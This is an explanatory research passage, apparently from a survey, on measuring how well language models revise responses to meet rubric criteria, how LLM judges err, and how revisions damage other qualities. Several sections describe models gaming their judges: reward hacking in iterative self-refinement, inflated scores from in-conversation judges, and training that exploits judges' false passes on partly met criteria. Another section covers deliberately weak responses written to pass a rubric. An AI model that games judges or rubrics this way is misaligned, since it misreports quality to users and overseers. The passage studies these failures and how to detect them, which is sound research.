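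The revise-and-recheck test resembles the task that went well, because its judge reads one revision and looks for one stated thing. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their judge the exact repair to look for. With a criterion such as "the instructions should be safe to run", the judge would have to find the missing condition itself. How reliable a verdict is probably depends on how much of the answer the criterion contains. "The talk should name its sample size" nearly specifies where to look, but to apply "the talk should draw only justified conclusions", the judge must find a flaw in the argument that the reviser missed.

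### Revisions that satisfy the judge and not the standard

A reviser can also move toward whatever the judge happens to reward. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They took 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions, depth, details and style, gave it an overall score, and wrote suggestions. Another copy revised the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds.

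The researchers varied whether each copy could see one or three earlier rounds. Four combinations and 23 essays gave 92 sequences of drafts for each model. Three people scored each draft with the same rubric, and nobody read two drafts from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores leveled off and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on conventions, which covers grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its later drafts were still improving.

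A third copy of the model scored each draft without access to any earlier draft or discussion, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from judging inside the conversation, not simply from using a model as the judge. The inflation was clear when the judge and the writer were given the same number of earlier rounds, but it was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. Chance also affected the scores. In one published sequence, GPT-3.5 appears to have returned an essay unchanged, yet the judge lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7.

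The judge in the EvalAgent experiment saw one text at a time, so it was not open to this bias, but it was open to another. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a judge's verdicts on the criteria as the reward. GPT-4o mini, which also judged EvalAgent's revisions, was the judge in half of the main runs, and GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked both judges.

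Judged against the panel's majority, GPT-4o mini wrongly passed a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its scientific verdicts on the untrained model's responses. It wrongly failed a criterion in 6.8% of the medical verdicts and 4.4% of the scientific ones.

Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria the judge had just begun to pass that all three panel members rejected. These newly passed criteria correspond to repairs in the revise-and-recheck test.

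| Judge that gave the reward | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

False passes were much more common among these new passes than among all verdicts. A response that clearly meets a criterion passes at every check and never counts as new, so the new passes include a larger share of doubtful cases. The actionability score counts only changed verdicts, so it likely has the same concentration of errors. If 39% of Claude's repairs on web-derived criteria were false, its score would drop from 0.79 to 0.48. This is only an illustration, because medical training puts different pressures on a model than a single revision of a writing task does.

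The false passes affected response quality. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false passes by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a talk might state a research question but not the reason for asking it, when the criterion requires both. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unstated. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as accepting a paragraph about research as a research question. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both, so a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes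 less often.

These experiments don't show which of a judge's weaknesses a model will discover. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this by planting known biases in a judge, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in responses. Knowing each bias in advance made it possible to see when the model began to exploit it.

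### Criteria that a weak response can pass

Even a faultless judge would pass some bad revisions, because a response can satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria required only that something be present in the response.

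The combined score can hide such a loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, with a weighted sum, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the reward by meeting easier ones.

*Rubricon* looks for weak criteria before anyone uses the rubric. In one step, a model writes the worst plausible response that still meets every criterion. A second model, which sees the request and the response but not the rubric, lists the response's faults. A third model call turns any fault that the rubric missed into a new criterion.

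In another step, the researchers collect responses from a strong model and a weak one, and drop any criterion for which the weak model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher. They also drop criteria that an evasive response could pass, including many prohibitions, demands for hedging, and criteria that reward announcing a method. For example, a response can meet "provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures" without calculating anything, so in their pruning instructions the researchers suggest requiring the calculated result instead.

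A criterion can penalize the better response. In one example, a user wrote that a friend had eaten peanuts, had severe throat swelling and was struggling to breathe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on physicians' criteria, 0.338 to 0.208. An intermediate version of the generated rubric reversed this order, partly because of a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude failed this criterion for writing "what you're describing is anaphylaxis", while Gemini passed with "could be". Any reviser could fix Claude's response by adding "could be", and the judge would be right to pass it, but the emergency warning would be less direct. Pruning removed the criterion and restored the physicians' order.

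Across four benchmarks, scores from the generated and expert rubrics had an average rank correlation of 0.364 for the first selected draft and 0.428 after two rounds of additions and pruning. In the first round, writing deliberately weak responses raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. Agreement with experts improved but is still modest.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker to search for weak responses. The attacker writes a response meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes its fault. In one illustration, the rubric requires only that the response name the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The attack succeeds if the usual judge passes the response on every criterion and a second judge, which can't see the criteria, confirms that the fault is present and serious. A repair model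 then changes the rubric as little as possible. The system keeps the change only if the faulty response now fails and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are preserved. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. The better response scored higher 70.11% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request, and 77.09% of the time with the repaired rubrics. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults and wrote no response, and 72.80% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. Most of the improvement therefore required the attacker to write a deliberately bad response that passed the rubric. On one benchmark the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the rubrics improved mainly through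 better criteria.

A tester could attack a single criterion in the same way. For "the talk should state a clear research question", the tester might put a question on the first slide and then talk about something unrelated. The tester could then repair the criterion by requiring a question that the rest of the talk tries to answer. The repaired criterion would probably have a lower actionability score, because the reviser could no longer meet it by adding one sentence.

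The method uses one model as the attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer. These roles therefore share blind spots, and a fault the model can't recognize may go uncorrected in every round. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

### Comparing the remedies

Programs give the most reliable verdicts on the criteria they can check. A program that counts words makes no random errors, and polished prose doesn't affect its count. In the study by Harada and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4o greatly overstated how often responses followed all five instructions. But few of the criteria that people care about can be checked by counting. A program that looked for a question mark, for example, would consistently pass talks that should fail.

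Hiding from the judge which text is the revision takes almost no effort, and the results of Pan and colleagues suggest that it prevents a large bias. The tester can shuffle first drafts and revisions together and have the judge read them one at a time. This works only if nothing in the revision shows that it is one, such as an opening like "I have now added a research question". Don-Yehiya and colleagues told their revisers not to mention that they were revising. Even then, a reviser that has seen the criterion may repeat its wording, which may influence the judge.

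A second judge from another model family can be used to check the first judge's verdicts at moderate cost. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one to calculate an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge from another family rejects. Calculating the same fraction for revisions would give a quick warning of false passes, but it would not be an error rate, because the stronger judge makes mistakes too. Changing the family also won't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. In the tests for *Rubricon*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed with experts about equally well, with kappas from 0.556 to 0.581. The second judge is useful because it identifies cases where the two judges disagree, which a person can then read.

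Requiring several judges to agree rejects more good revisions. If three judges each wrongly fail 10% of good revisions, independently of one another, a rule that all three must pass a revision would reject 27% of the good ones. The rule would almost eliminate false passes, but only if the judges also made those mistakes independently.

Asking for quoted evidence addresses a narrower problem. *Rubricon*'s judge answers only yes or no, so readers can't see which sentence it based its answer on. A judge could instead quote the sentence that meets the criterion, and a program could confirm that the sentence is in the response. Going by the causes that Mahmoud and colleagues identified, this should help most with claims that the judge inferred but the response never made, which were 17.9% of the false passes. Requiring a separate quotation for each part of a criterion might also catch many of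 the 32.9% in which a required part was missing. Quotations would help less with the 21.1% in which the response was merely on the right topic, because the judge could quote an irrelevant sentence and still count it as meeting the criterion. A quotation also can't show that a talk is concise or that it leaves something out.

Of the checks here, only human review can reveal an error that all the models share, and only if the reviewers know the subject. On 367 professional criteria, GPT-5 mini agreed with experts 72.5% of the time, and non-experts agreed with them 64.0% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing two long technical responses was too difficult for their annotators to do reliably, and the annotators could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new faults.

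Human readings are expensive, so a tester should use most of them on the verdicts that changed. Suppose the judge fails 200 drafts and passes 160 of them after revision, for a score of 0.80. A person reads the drafts and revisions for 50 of those 160, without knowing which is which. In 5 cases the draft already met the criterion, and in 8 the revision still doesn't, which leaves 37 real repairs, or 74%. At that rate, about 118 of the 160 are real repairs, and the score falls to 0.59, give or take 0.10. A full correction would also remove the wrongly failed drafts from the 200 and look for real repairs among the 40 revisions the judge rejected.

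## Whether to keep criteria that score high and drop those that score low

Suppose reliable judges and control revisions have produced an accurate score for every criterion in a rubric for academic talks. "The talk should state a clear research question" scores 0.85, and "the talk should answer the strongest objection to its finding" scores 0.15. Shortening the rubric by keeping the first and dropping the second could be sensible when giving feedback to one model, but it would probably spoil a benchmark.

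### Criteria that a model can learn from

The simplest reason to keep high-scoring criteria is that they are more useful as feedback. A reviser with time for three separate revisions would usually succeed in two or three of them with criteria that score 0.85, and often in none with criteria that score 0.15.

Training adds a more technical reason. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, compares several responses to the same request. It uses the formula from the TAIScore experiment, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four drafts of the coffee talk, and each draft earns one point if it meets the only criterion.

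| Drafts that pass | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When the drafts all fail or all pass, each reward equals the average, so there is no signal. (The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

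In a longer rubric, a criterion that every draft fails does little harm. Suppose the rubric also requires an original experiment, which none of the four drafts reports, and each criterion is now worth half a point. The rewards become 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation also halves, so the signals stay at +1.73 and −0.58. The extra criterion only adds four calls to the judge.

A high actionability score doesn't guarantee a training signal either, because the reviser sees the criterion and a model in training often sees only the request. In *RuACT*, putting the criterion in the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%. If every question had those average rates, about 9% of groups of eight answers written without the criterion would contain both a pass and a fail, compared with 52% of groups written with it. A developer choosing criteria for training should therefore check how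 much first attempts differ.

In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) made requests harder when a model's responses to them did not differ. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 real user requests, with Qwen3-8B as both judge and tutor. Before each of three passes through the data, the tutor compared two of Qwen3-1.7B's responses to each request. If the two were equally good, took the same approach and had no meaningful weakness, the tutor added a requirement to the request and matching criteria to the rubric.

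One user asked for a friendly email telling an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. Every sampled email scored 100. The tutor then added a requirement to name the company policy, and the average on the original criteria fell to 92.5, with a standard deviation of 14.9. The resulting difference in scores was not very useful, because the user had never named the policy and the researchers count an email containing the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" as meeting the requirement.

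The untrained model averaged 49.12 on five measures from three instruction-following benchmarks. Training raised this to 50.51 with fixed rubrics, 51.04 with rubrics adapted to the model's current weaknesses, and 51.96 with the tutor. The tutor also ranked first under a second judge. The margins are small, and the published standard errors account for variation between repeated evaluations but not between training runs.

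These results support matching training difficulty to the model, but they don't support dropping the criteria the model fails. The tutor acts only when both responses are good, and then it makes the request harder. It does nothing about a request on which every response fails.

### What a filter would remove

A benchmark needs criteria that current models fail. Suppose the best model meets seven of a rubric's ten criteria and can't revise its response to meet the other three. Dropping those three would raise its score to 100%. A later model that met the same seven and two of the dropped criteria would also score 100%, so the scores wouldn't show the improvement.

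The choice of reviser would also determine which criteria are kept. When Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models with exact feedback, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filtering with the weaker model would discard most of the requirements in those tests, while filtering with the stronger model would discard almost none.

Filtering might also favor style over substance. When Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric scores as a training reward, criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unresolved. Almost any reviser can add emojis to a dance video caption, which EvalAgent's annotators rated as only nice to have, but answering the strongest objection to a finding takes more thought and matters more.

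Educational testing has a way to keep hard questions without letting them distort the results. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics by estimating a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$ for each criterion. In the standard two-parameter model, a response of quality $\theta$ passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

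With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, a response passes 0.2% of the time at quality 0, 12% at quality 2 and 50% at quality 3. Such a criterion barely distinguishes weak responses from one another, but it becomes very informative once a model's responses approach quality 3.

Yazdani and colleagues estimate each response's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures instead of adding up fixed points. On hard and very hard criteria for medical and scientific questions, their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO. This suggests hard criteria can be useful in training as long as some responses meet them.

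### Why scores expire

As models improve, fewer first responses fail a criterion, so there are fewer to revise. Once every first response meets the criterion, its actionability score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

To replace a saturated criterion during training, *RARE* (2026) has a model compare the current responses, find a difference in quality, and write a new criterion worth the same number of points. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead makes the existing criterion stricter. For example, a stricter penalty must still apply to every response the old version penalized and also catch subtler cases of the same fault.

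During training, the rubric generator in *EvoRubric* proposes new criteria and stores up to ten for each request. The system leaves a stored criterion out of the current reward if all the current responses pass it or all fail it. It deletes the criterion if they all pass. If they all fail, it keeps the criterion until newer ones displace it, so the criterion can contribute later if some responses begin to meet it.

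With Qwen3-8B, *EvoRubric* averaged 56.28 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.19 for evolving rubrics from a separate, untrained generator and 52.90 for fixed rubrics. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the storage rule.

A saturated criterion can still be useful outside training, for detecting losses. If a later model stops including research questions, a rubric without that criterion won't reveal the change. Skalnes and colleagues found that model-written rubrics were better at detecting losses than at guiding improvements. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its health answers to meet every criterion in a rubric written by Qwen3.8-27B, the answers did no better on physicians' criteria. With a rubric by Claude Opus 5, they improved slightly. However, edits that made answers fail the model-written criteria also substantially lowered their scores on the physicians'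 criteria.

### What else a revision changes

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* measured how revising a report for one criterion affected the others. Each of five AI research agents revised its report after feedback on one criterion the report had failed. In another condition, the agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it.

| Agent | Fully met the targeted criterion | Share of covered criteria that got worse | Share that got worse without specific feedback |
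|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 11.4% |

Feedback on a single criterion worked more than 90% of the time when judged by that criterion alone. But coverage of the whole rubric fell on all three datasets for four of the five agents. The last column is a control, since any revision can do damage and a judge can give inconsistent verdicts. Feedback on one criterion did 1.7 to 4.5 times as much damage as a general request to revise. More careful prompts and a separate revising agent did not solve the problem.

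Yen and colleagues reported a much lower break rate of 2.1%, but their critiques addressed the whole rubric, whereas these agents were told about one criterion. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* also counts a drop from full to partial coverage as damage.

Even a low rate of damage can outweigh the repairs when a draft already meets many criteria. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect. Suppose a revision repairs its target with probability $A$ and breaks a share $B$ of the $m$ criteria that the draft already meets. If all criteria count equally, the expected net gain is $A - mB$. If $A$ is 0.92 and $B$ is 0.30, the gain is positive only when the draft already meets three criteria or fewer. If $B$ is 0.021 instead, the gain is positive for up to 43.

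Sometimes the criterion itself is faulty. *RubricRefine* (2026) uses rubrics to check and revise an AI agent's tool calls before they run. On a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues, the researchers found 62 cases in which an agent without the rubric made the correct call but the revised call was wrong. In one dialogue, the user had changed a registration and now needed to cancel it. The rubric was based on the earlier steps, so the correct cancellation did not meet it, and the revision moved toward changing the registration again.

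Revising to satisfy a rubric can also make responses longer. In one training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether responses met criteria that require something to be absent. The researchers don't claim that the rubric caused the growth. In Rao and Callison-Burch's training experiment, validation responses became 33% shorter while their rubric scores rose.

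A loss of voice is harder to detect because few rubrics cover it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students made small revisions that moved the essays in different directions, while the models made larger revisions that moved them in a common direction.

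The models cut pronoun frequency by 40% to 60% in general revisions and by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Some of the models' edits also changed the meaning. One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

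*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, found that telling the model to preserve the writer's voice reduced stylistic changes by about a third, but that the text still shifted in the same direction.

### Rechecking the whole rubric

To catch damage to other criteria, a tester can add four steps to the revise-and-recheck test:

1. Judge the first draft on every criterion, twice, to see how often verdicts change on identical text.
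2. Revise the draft for one failed criterion and tell the reviser which criteria the draft already meets.
3. Judge the revision on every criterion, without telling the judge which one was the target.
4. Keep the revision only if the target now passes and the gain outweighs any new failures. Otherwise, go back to the previous draft.

In the second step, the reviser should edit only the passages that need to change. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) takes this approach because rewriting a whole response often violates requirements that the original met.

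The fourth step depends on the task. For a contract, the tester might require every criterion to pass in the same draft, as Jiang and colleagues do. For a talk, it may be enough to protect a few essential criteria and accept a small loss on the others. Either way, the tester should publish the repair rate and the break rate together.

If a draft fails 11 of 22 criteria and gets a separate revision for each, rechecking every criterion on every revision takes 242 verdicts, compared with 11 for checking only the criterion each revision targets. When a reviser makes repeated attempts, the tester can avoid some of these verdicts by stopping once the reviser starts to repeat itself. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, 84.8% of the failed sequences on exact-length tasks included a draft identical to an earlier one, and sequences with more repetition were less likely to succeed later.

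Rechecking the revision against the whole rubric still misses anything the rubric leaves out. A word count will catch most unwanted increases in length, but someone has to read both versions to notice that the revision has lost the original's voice or reversed its argument.

### Other measures of rubric quality

Most work on rubric quality measures something other than actionability. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) want criteria that distinguish good responses from bad ones, cover the important qualities and do not overlap. Their system samples eight responses to a request, and if more than two of them meet a criterion, it splits that criterion into narrower ones. It removes criteria that overlap heavily or that favor a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, and gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts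 tend to agree with one another.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics by having GPT-4o choose the better of two responses. Without a rubric, it was right 55.6% of the time. Using a rubric that GPT-4o wrote from the request alone lowered accuracy to 42.9%, while using the full method raised it to 73.3%. The method does not filter criteria for actionability. It would not split a criterion that none of the eight responses meets, however hard that criterion is to act on.

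Actionability scores don't measure whether criteria overlap or whether together they cover what matters. "State a clear research question" and "make clear what the study is trying to find out" might both score 0.85, though a rubric needs only one of them. A rubric with only that criterion would have a high average score but miss almost everything else that makes a talk good.

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 85 rubrics and grouped the faults into eight types, including missing criteria, redundant criteria, unnecessarily strict requirements, and similar scores for responses of different quality. None of the eight is about whether a model can revise a response to meet a criterion. Judges using rubrics with more faults disagreed with human preferences more often, but the correlation was only 0.162. Counting faults is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether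 judgments made with a rubric match people's choices.

Coverage is hard to measure reliably. Skalnes and colleagues compared model-written criteria with physicians' criteria and got a match score of about 0.5 out of 1 with one definition of similarity, but as little as 0.1 with a stricter one. Scoring responses with the two kinds of rubric also gave moderate agreement on which responses were better. Neither measure showed how little meeting the model-written criteria would improve the answers.

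### How to read a low score

For a benchmark, a low score is a reason to check whether anyone can meet the criterion. Two of the three task types that Jiang and colleagues used come with a human-written text that meets every requirement, so a model's failure on those tasks can't mean they are impossible. For example, if an expert can write a talk that answers the strongest objection, and other experts agree this makes the talk better, the criterion belongs in the benchmark even if every current model fails it.

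When the purpose is feedback, a low score means that this reviser needs something else, perhaps a critique of the particular draft, a tool, or a clearer version of the criterion. A clearer version has to keep the same standard. Changing "answer the strongest objection" to "mention an objection" would raise the score by lowering the standard. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against this by letting a model clarify an ambiguous criterion but not add a requirement or weaken one that the response has failed.

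In training, a low actionability score matters less than whether some first drafts pass the criterion and others fail. Suppose 30% of first drafts answer the strongest objection, but the reviser can repair only 15% of the rest. About 94% of groups of eight drafts would still contain both a pass and a fail, so training could learn from the difference. If all the drafts fail, the developer can leave the criterion out of the reward and try it again on a later version of the model.

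## What separates stating a standard from achieving it

If the revised coffee talk still doesn't answer the strongest objection to its finding, the low score doesn't show why. Teachers had this problem long before language models existed. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, tried to explain why students often improve little even when teachers judge their work accurately and regularly.

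### Three conditions for closing a gap

Sadler started from Ramaprasad's 1983 definition, which says that information about the gap between a performance and the level it should reach counts as feedback only if someone uses it to alter that gap. So a mark of 6 out of 10 isn't feedback if the student can't tell what to change from it. Sadler called such marks "dangling data". The revise-and-recheck test applies much the same standard to criteria, because a criterion counts as actionable only when a reviser uses it to turn a fail into a pass.

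According to Sadler, a learner has to do three things to improve:

1. Know the standard.
2. Compare the current work with it.
3. Act in a way that closes at least some of the gap.

Each one is necessary, and the learner needs all three at once, while still producing the work.

Reading a criterion may not be enough to know the standard. A student who is told that an essay lacks coherence may not know which parts should connect, or how. Coherence also means something different in a painting. Sadler recommended combining written descriptions with several examples, because one example can't show the different ways good work can meet a standard.

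Judging work and producing it are separate abilities. A student may recognize the theme of a novel once someone else has named it but be unable to find the theme of an unfamiliar novel. Art critics can judge paintings they could never paint. Knowing what is wrong with a misspelled word is almost enough to fix it, but the more complex the task, the less knowing the fault helps. Sadler made this point again in 1998, warning teachers not to assume that students who receive feedback will know what to do with it.

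Sadler wanted students to learn to do all this for themselves, so that their next essay would be better. The revise-and-recheck test only checks whether a model can use a criterion to fix one response. A model that adds a research question to one talk may leave one out of the next, unless a developer trains the model or puts the criterion in the prompt again.

### What each kind of information adds

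*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2025) comes close to testing the three conditions one at a time. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from South Korean universities and the California Bar Exam, mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford, and very hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no items.

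A model answers the problem and then has up to four chances to revise, for a total of five turns. GPT-4.1 judges every version against the checklist, and a response passes only if it meets every item. The researchers varied what the model learned before revising:

- With no guidance, it hears only that it should keep refining its response, or stop if nothing is left to improve.
- With the checklist, it sees every item but not the judge's verdicts.
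- With guided refinement, it sees the items that its last response failed, each reworded as an instruction such as "The response should…".

The table gives the percentage of problems passed by two of the models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Fifth turn, no guidance | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| Fifth turn, shown the checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| Fifth turn, told which items failed | 94.7 | 69.7 |

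With no guidance, the model has to meet all three of Sadler's conditions by itself. The checklist supplies the standard, and the list of failed items also supplies the comparison. For Gemini, revising without guidance added 1.8 points, the checklist another 44.5, and the list of failed items another 18.9. Even with that list, Gemini didn't fix everything on 5.3% of problems. For Llama, revising without guidance took away 0.1 points, the checklist added 43.6, and the list of failed items added 21.5, leaving 30.3% of problems not fully fixed.

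The two models gained a similar number of points, but Llama had much more room to improve. The checklist closed 65% of Gemini's remaining gap and 46% of Llama's. Knowing which items had failed then closed 78% of what was left for Gemini and 42% for Llama. By this measure, Llama, the weaker model, made less use of both kinds of information.

Requiring every item to pass makes first responses look worse than they were. Gemini's first responses met 72.5% of the checklist items, and one guided revision raised that to 94.7%, a net repair of about 81% of the failed items. The same calculation gives 90% for Claude Opus 4.1, 74% for Llama 3.1 70B and 70% for GPT-4o. These rates are similar to EvalAgent's best actionability scores, although each revision had to address all the failed items at once.

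The comparison between conditions has two possible confounds. In guided refinement, the judge that grades the response also writes the list of failures, so the model gets repeated chances to satisfy that judge. In the other two conditions, the model may decide too early that it has finished. Models working without guidance typically stopped around the third or fourth turn, even though none passed a third of the problems.

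### Half the checklist

Lee, Kim and colleagues also gave the models feedback on only half of the checklist items. The models handled those items well but struggled with the rest.

In this condition, the undisclosed items serve as a control for the disclosed ones, because both apply to the same response and the same revision by the same model. If a second attempt alone produced the improvement, both halves should have improved about equally. The difference must come largely from disclosing the items, though the feedback may also lead a model to neglect other faults.

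### Larger models and guided refinement

Guided refinement helped larger models more, but not consistently. In the Llama family, the final pass rate was 1.8% for the 1B model, 20.9% for 3B, 30.1% for 8B and 69.7% for 70B, but 64.9% for 405B. A 30B Qwen3 model reached 89.5%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues write that most proprietary models and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters exceeded 90%. In their results, ten of the sixteen proprietary models exceeded 90%, but DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model of that size that did. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 98.4%.

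GPT-5 reached only 79.0%, although its first attempts were among the best. Its first responses passed almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (27.5% against 29.5%) but met far fewer of the individual items (53.4% against 72.5%). Missing or incomplete responses could explain this pattern. The researchers capped output at 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and a model that reasons at length could reach that limit before finishing its answer. If so, GPT-5's score is weak evidence of how well it can use feedback.

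### Whether the checklist gives away the answer

Some of the checklist items also help to solve the problem, so the 44.5 points that Gemini gained from the checklist don't measure the effect of stating the standard alone. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers then reviewed and corrected it. The instructions were to write items that could apply to any response, but also to include specific facts and intermediate conclusions from the reference answer.

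One biology question asks which three of eight descriptions of mimicry and camouflage are entirely correct. A checklist item requires the response to list the right ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". A model that sees this item can copy the answer without knowing any biology.

More often, the items reveal the method. In one programming puzzle, the task is to find the running time of the fastest program that can read instructions from a tape. The checklist requires the response to look at only the second character of each instruction, and to use a recognition step that takes 110 milliseconds instead of a comparison that takes 150. Finding those shortcuts is most of the puzzle, and the rest is mainly arithmetic.

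Other items reveal almost nothing about the answer. For example, one chess question lists the moves of a game and asks who played White. Its main item requires the response to identify that player correctly, which any reader of the question would already expect. This doesn't help a model that fails to recognize the game as Magnus Carlsen's.

The checklist can therefore supply part of the third condition, knowing how to act, as well as the first. Nearly half of the problems are in mathematics or statistics, where the answer obviously needs to be correct and the hard part is finding the method. Gemini would probably have gained less than 44.5 points from learning the standard alone. The difference could be measured by testing items that state only a requirement separately from items that contain part of the solution.

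High scores also don't guarantee correct answers. The judge sees the question, the response and the checklist, but not the reference answer. If an item requires naming the right chess player, the judge has to know who that was. In a check against human experts, GPT-4.1 agreed with 90% of their verdicts, so some of its passes may be wrong.

### When the feedback hides the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a less encouraging result with nearly ideal feedback. They gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, questions with known answers in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and the full worked solution where one existed, and had it write feedback. The model being tested then tried again with its earlier answers and the feedback in its prompt, for up to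 ten attempts in all.

A program masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The feedback could still show the model's errors and which steps to take, but the model had to produce the answer itself.

Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. The researchers estimated a ceiling for each task, which is the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback it received, allowing for faulty feedback. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the ceiling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they finished 3 to 8 points below it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems.

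Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, compared with about 47% when it learned only that each answer was wrong. On GPQA, the scores were 96.5% and about 86%. GPQA questions have four options, so a model with ten attempts can answer many of them by elimination.

### How the researchers sorted the remaining errors

To find out why some answers never became correct, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges and classify the failures. It labeled most of them "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was sound but the answering model failed to use it. The table gives the share of remaining errors in that category.

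| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Faulty feedback accounted for most of the other errors. In one example, a homeowner had missed two insurance payments before a fire. Feedback from GPT-4.1 mini steered the model toward the idea that the insurer's duty to pay depended on those payments, but the correct answer was that it did not.

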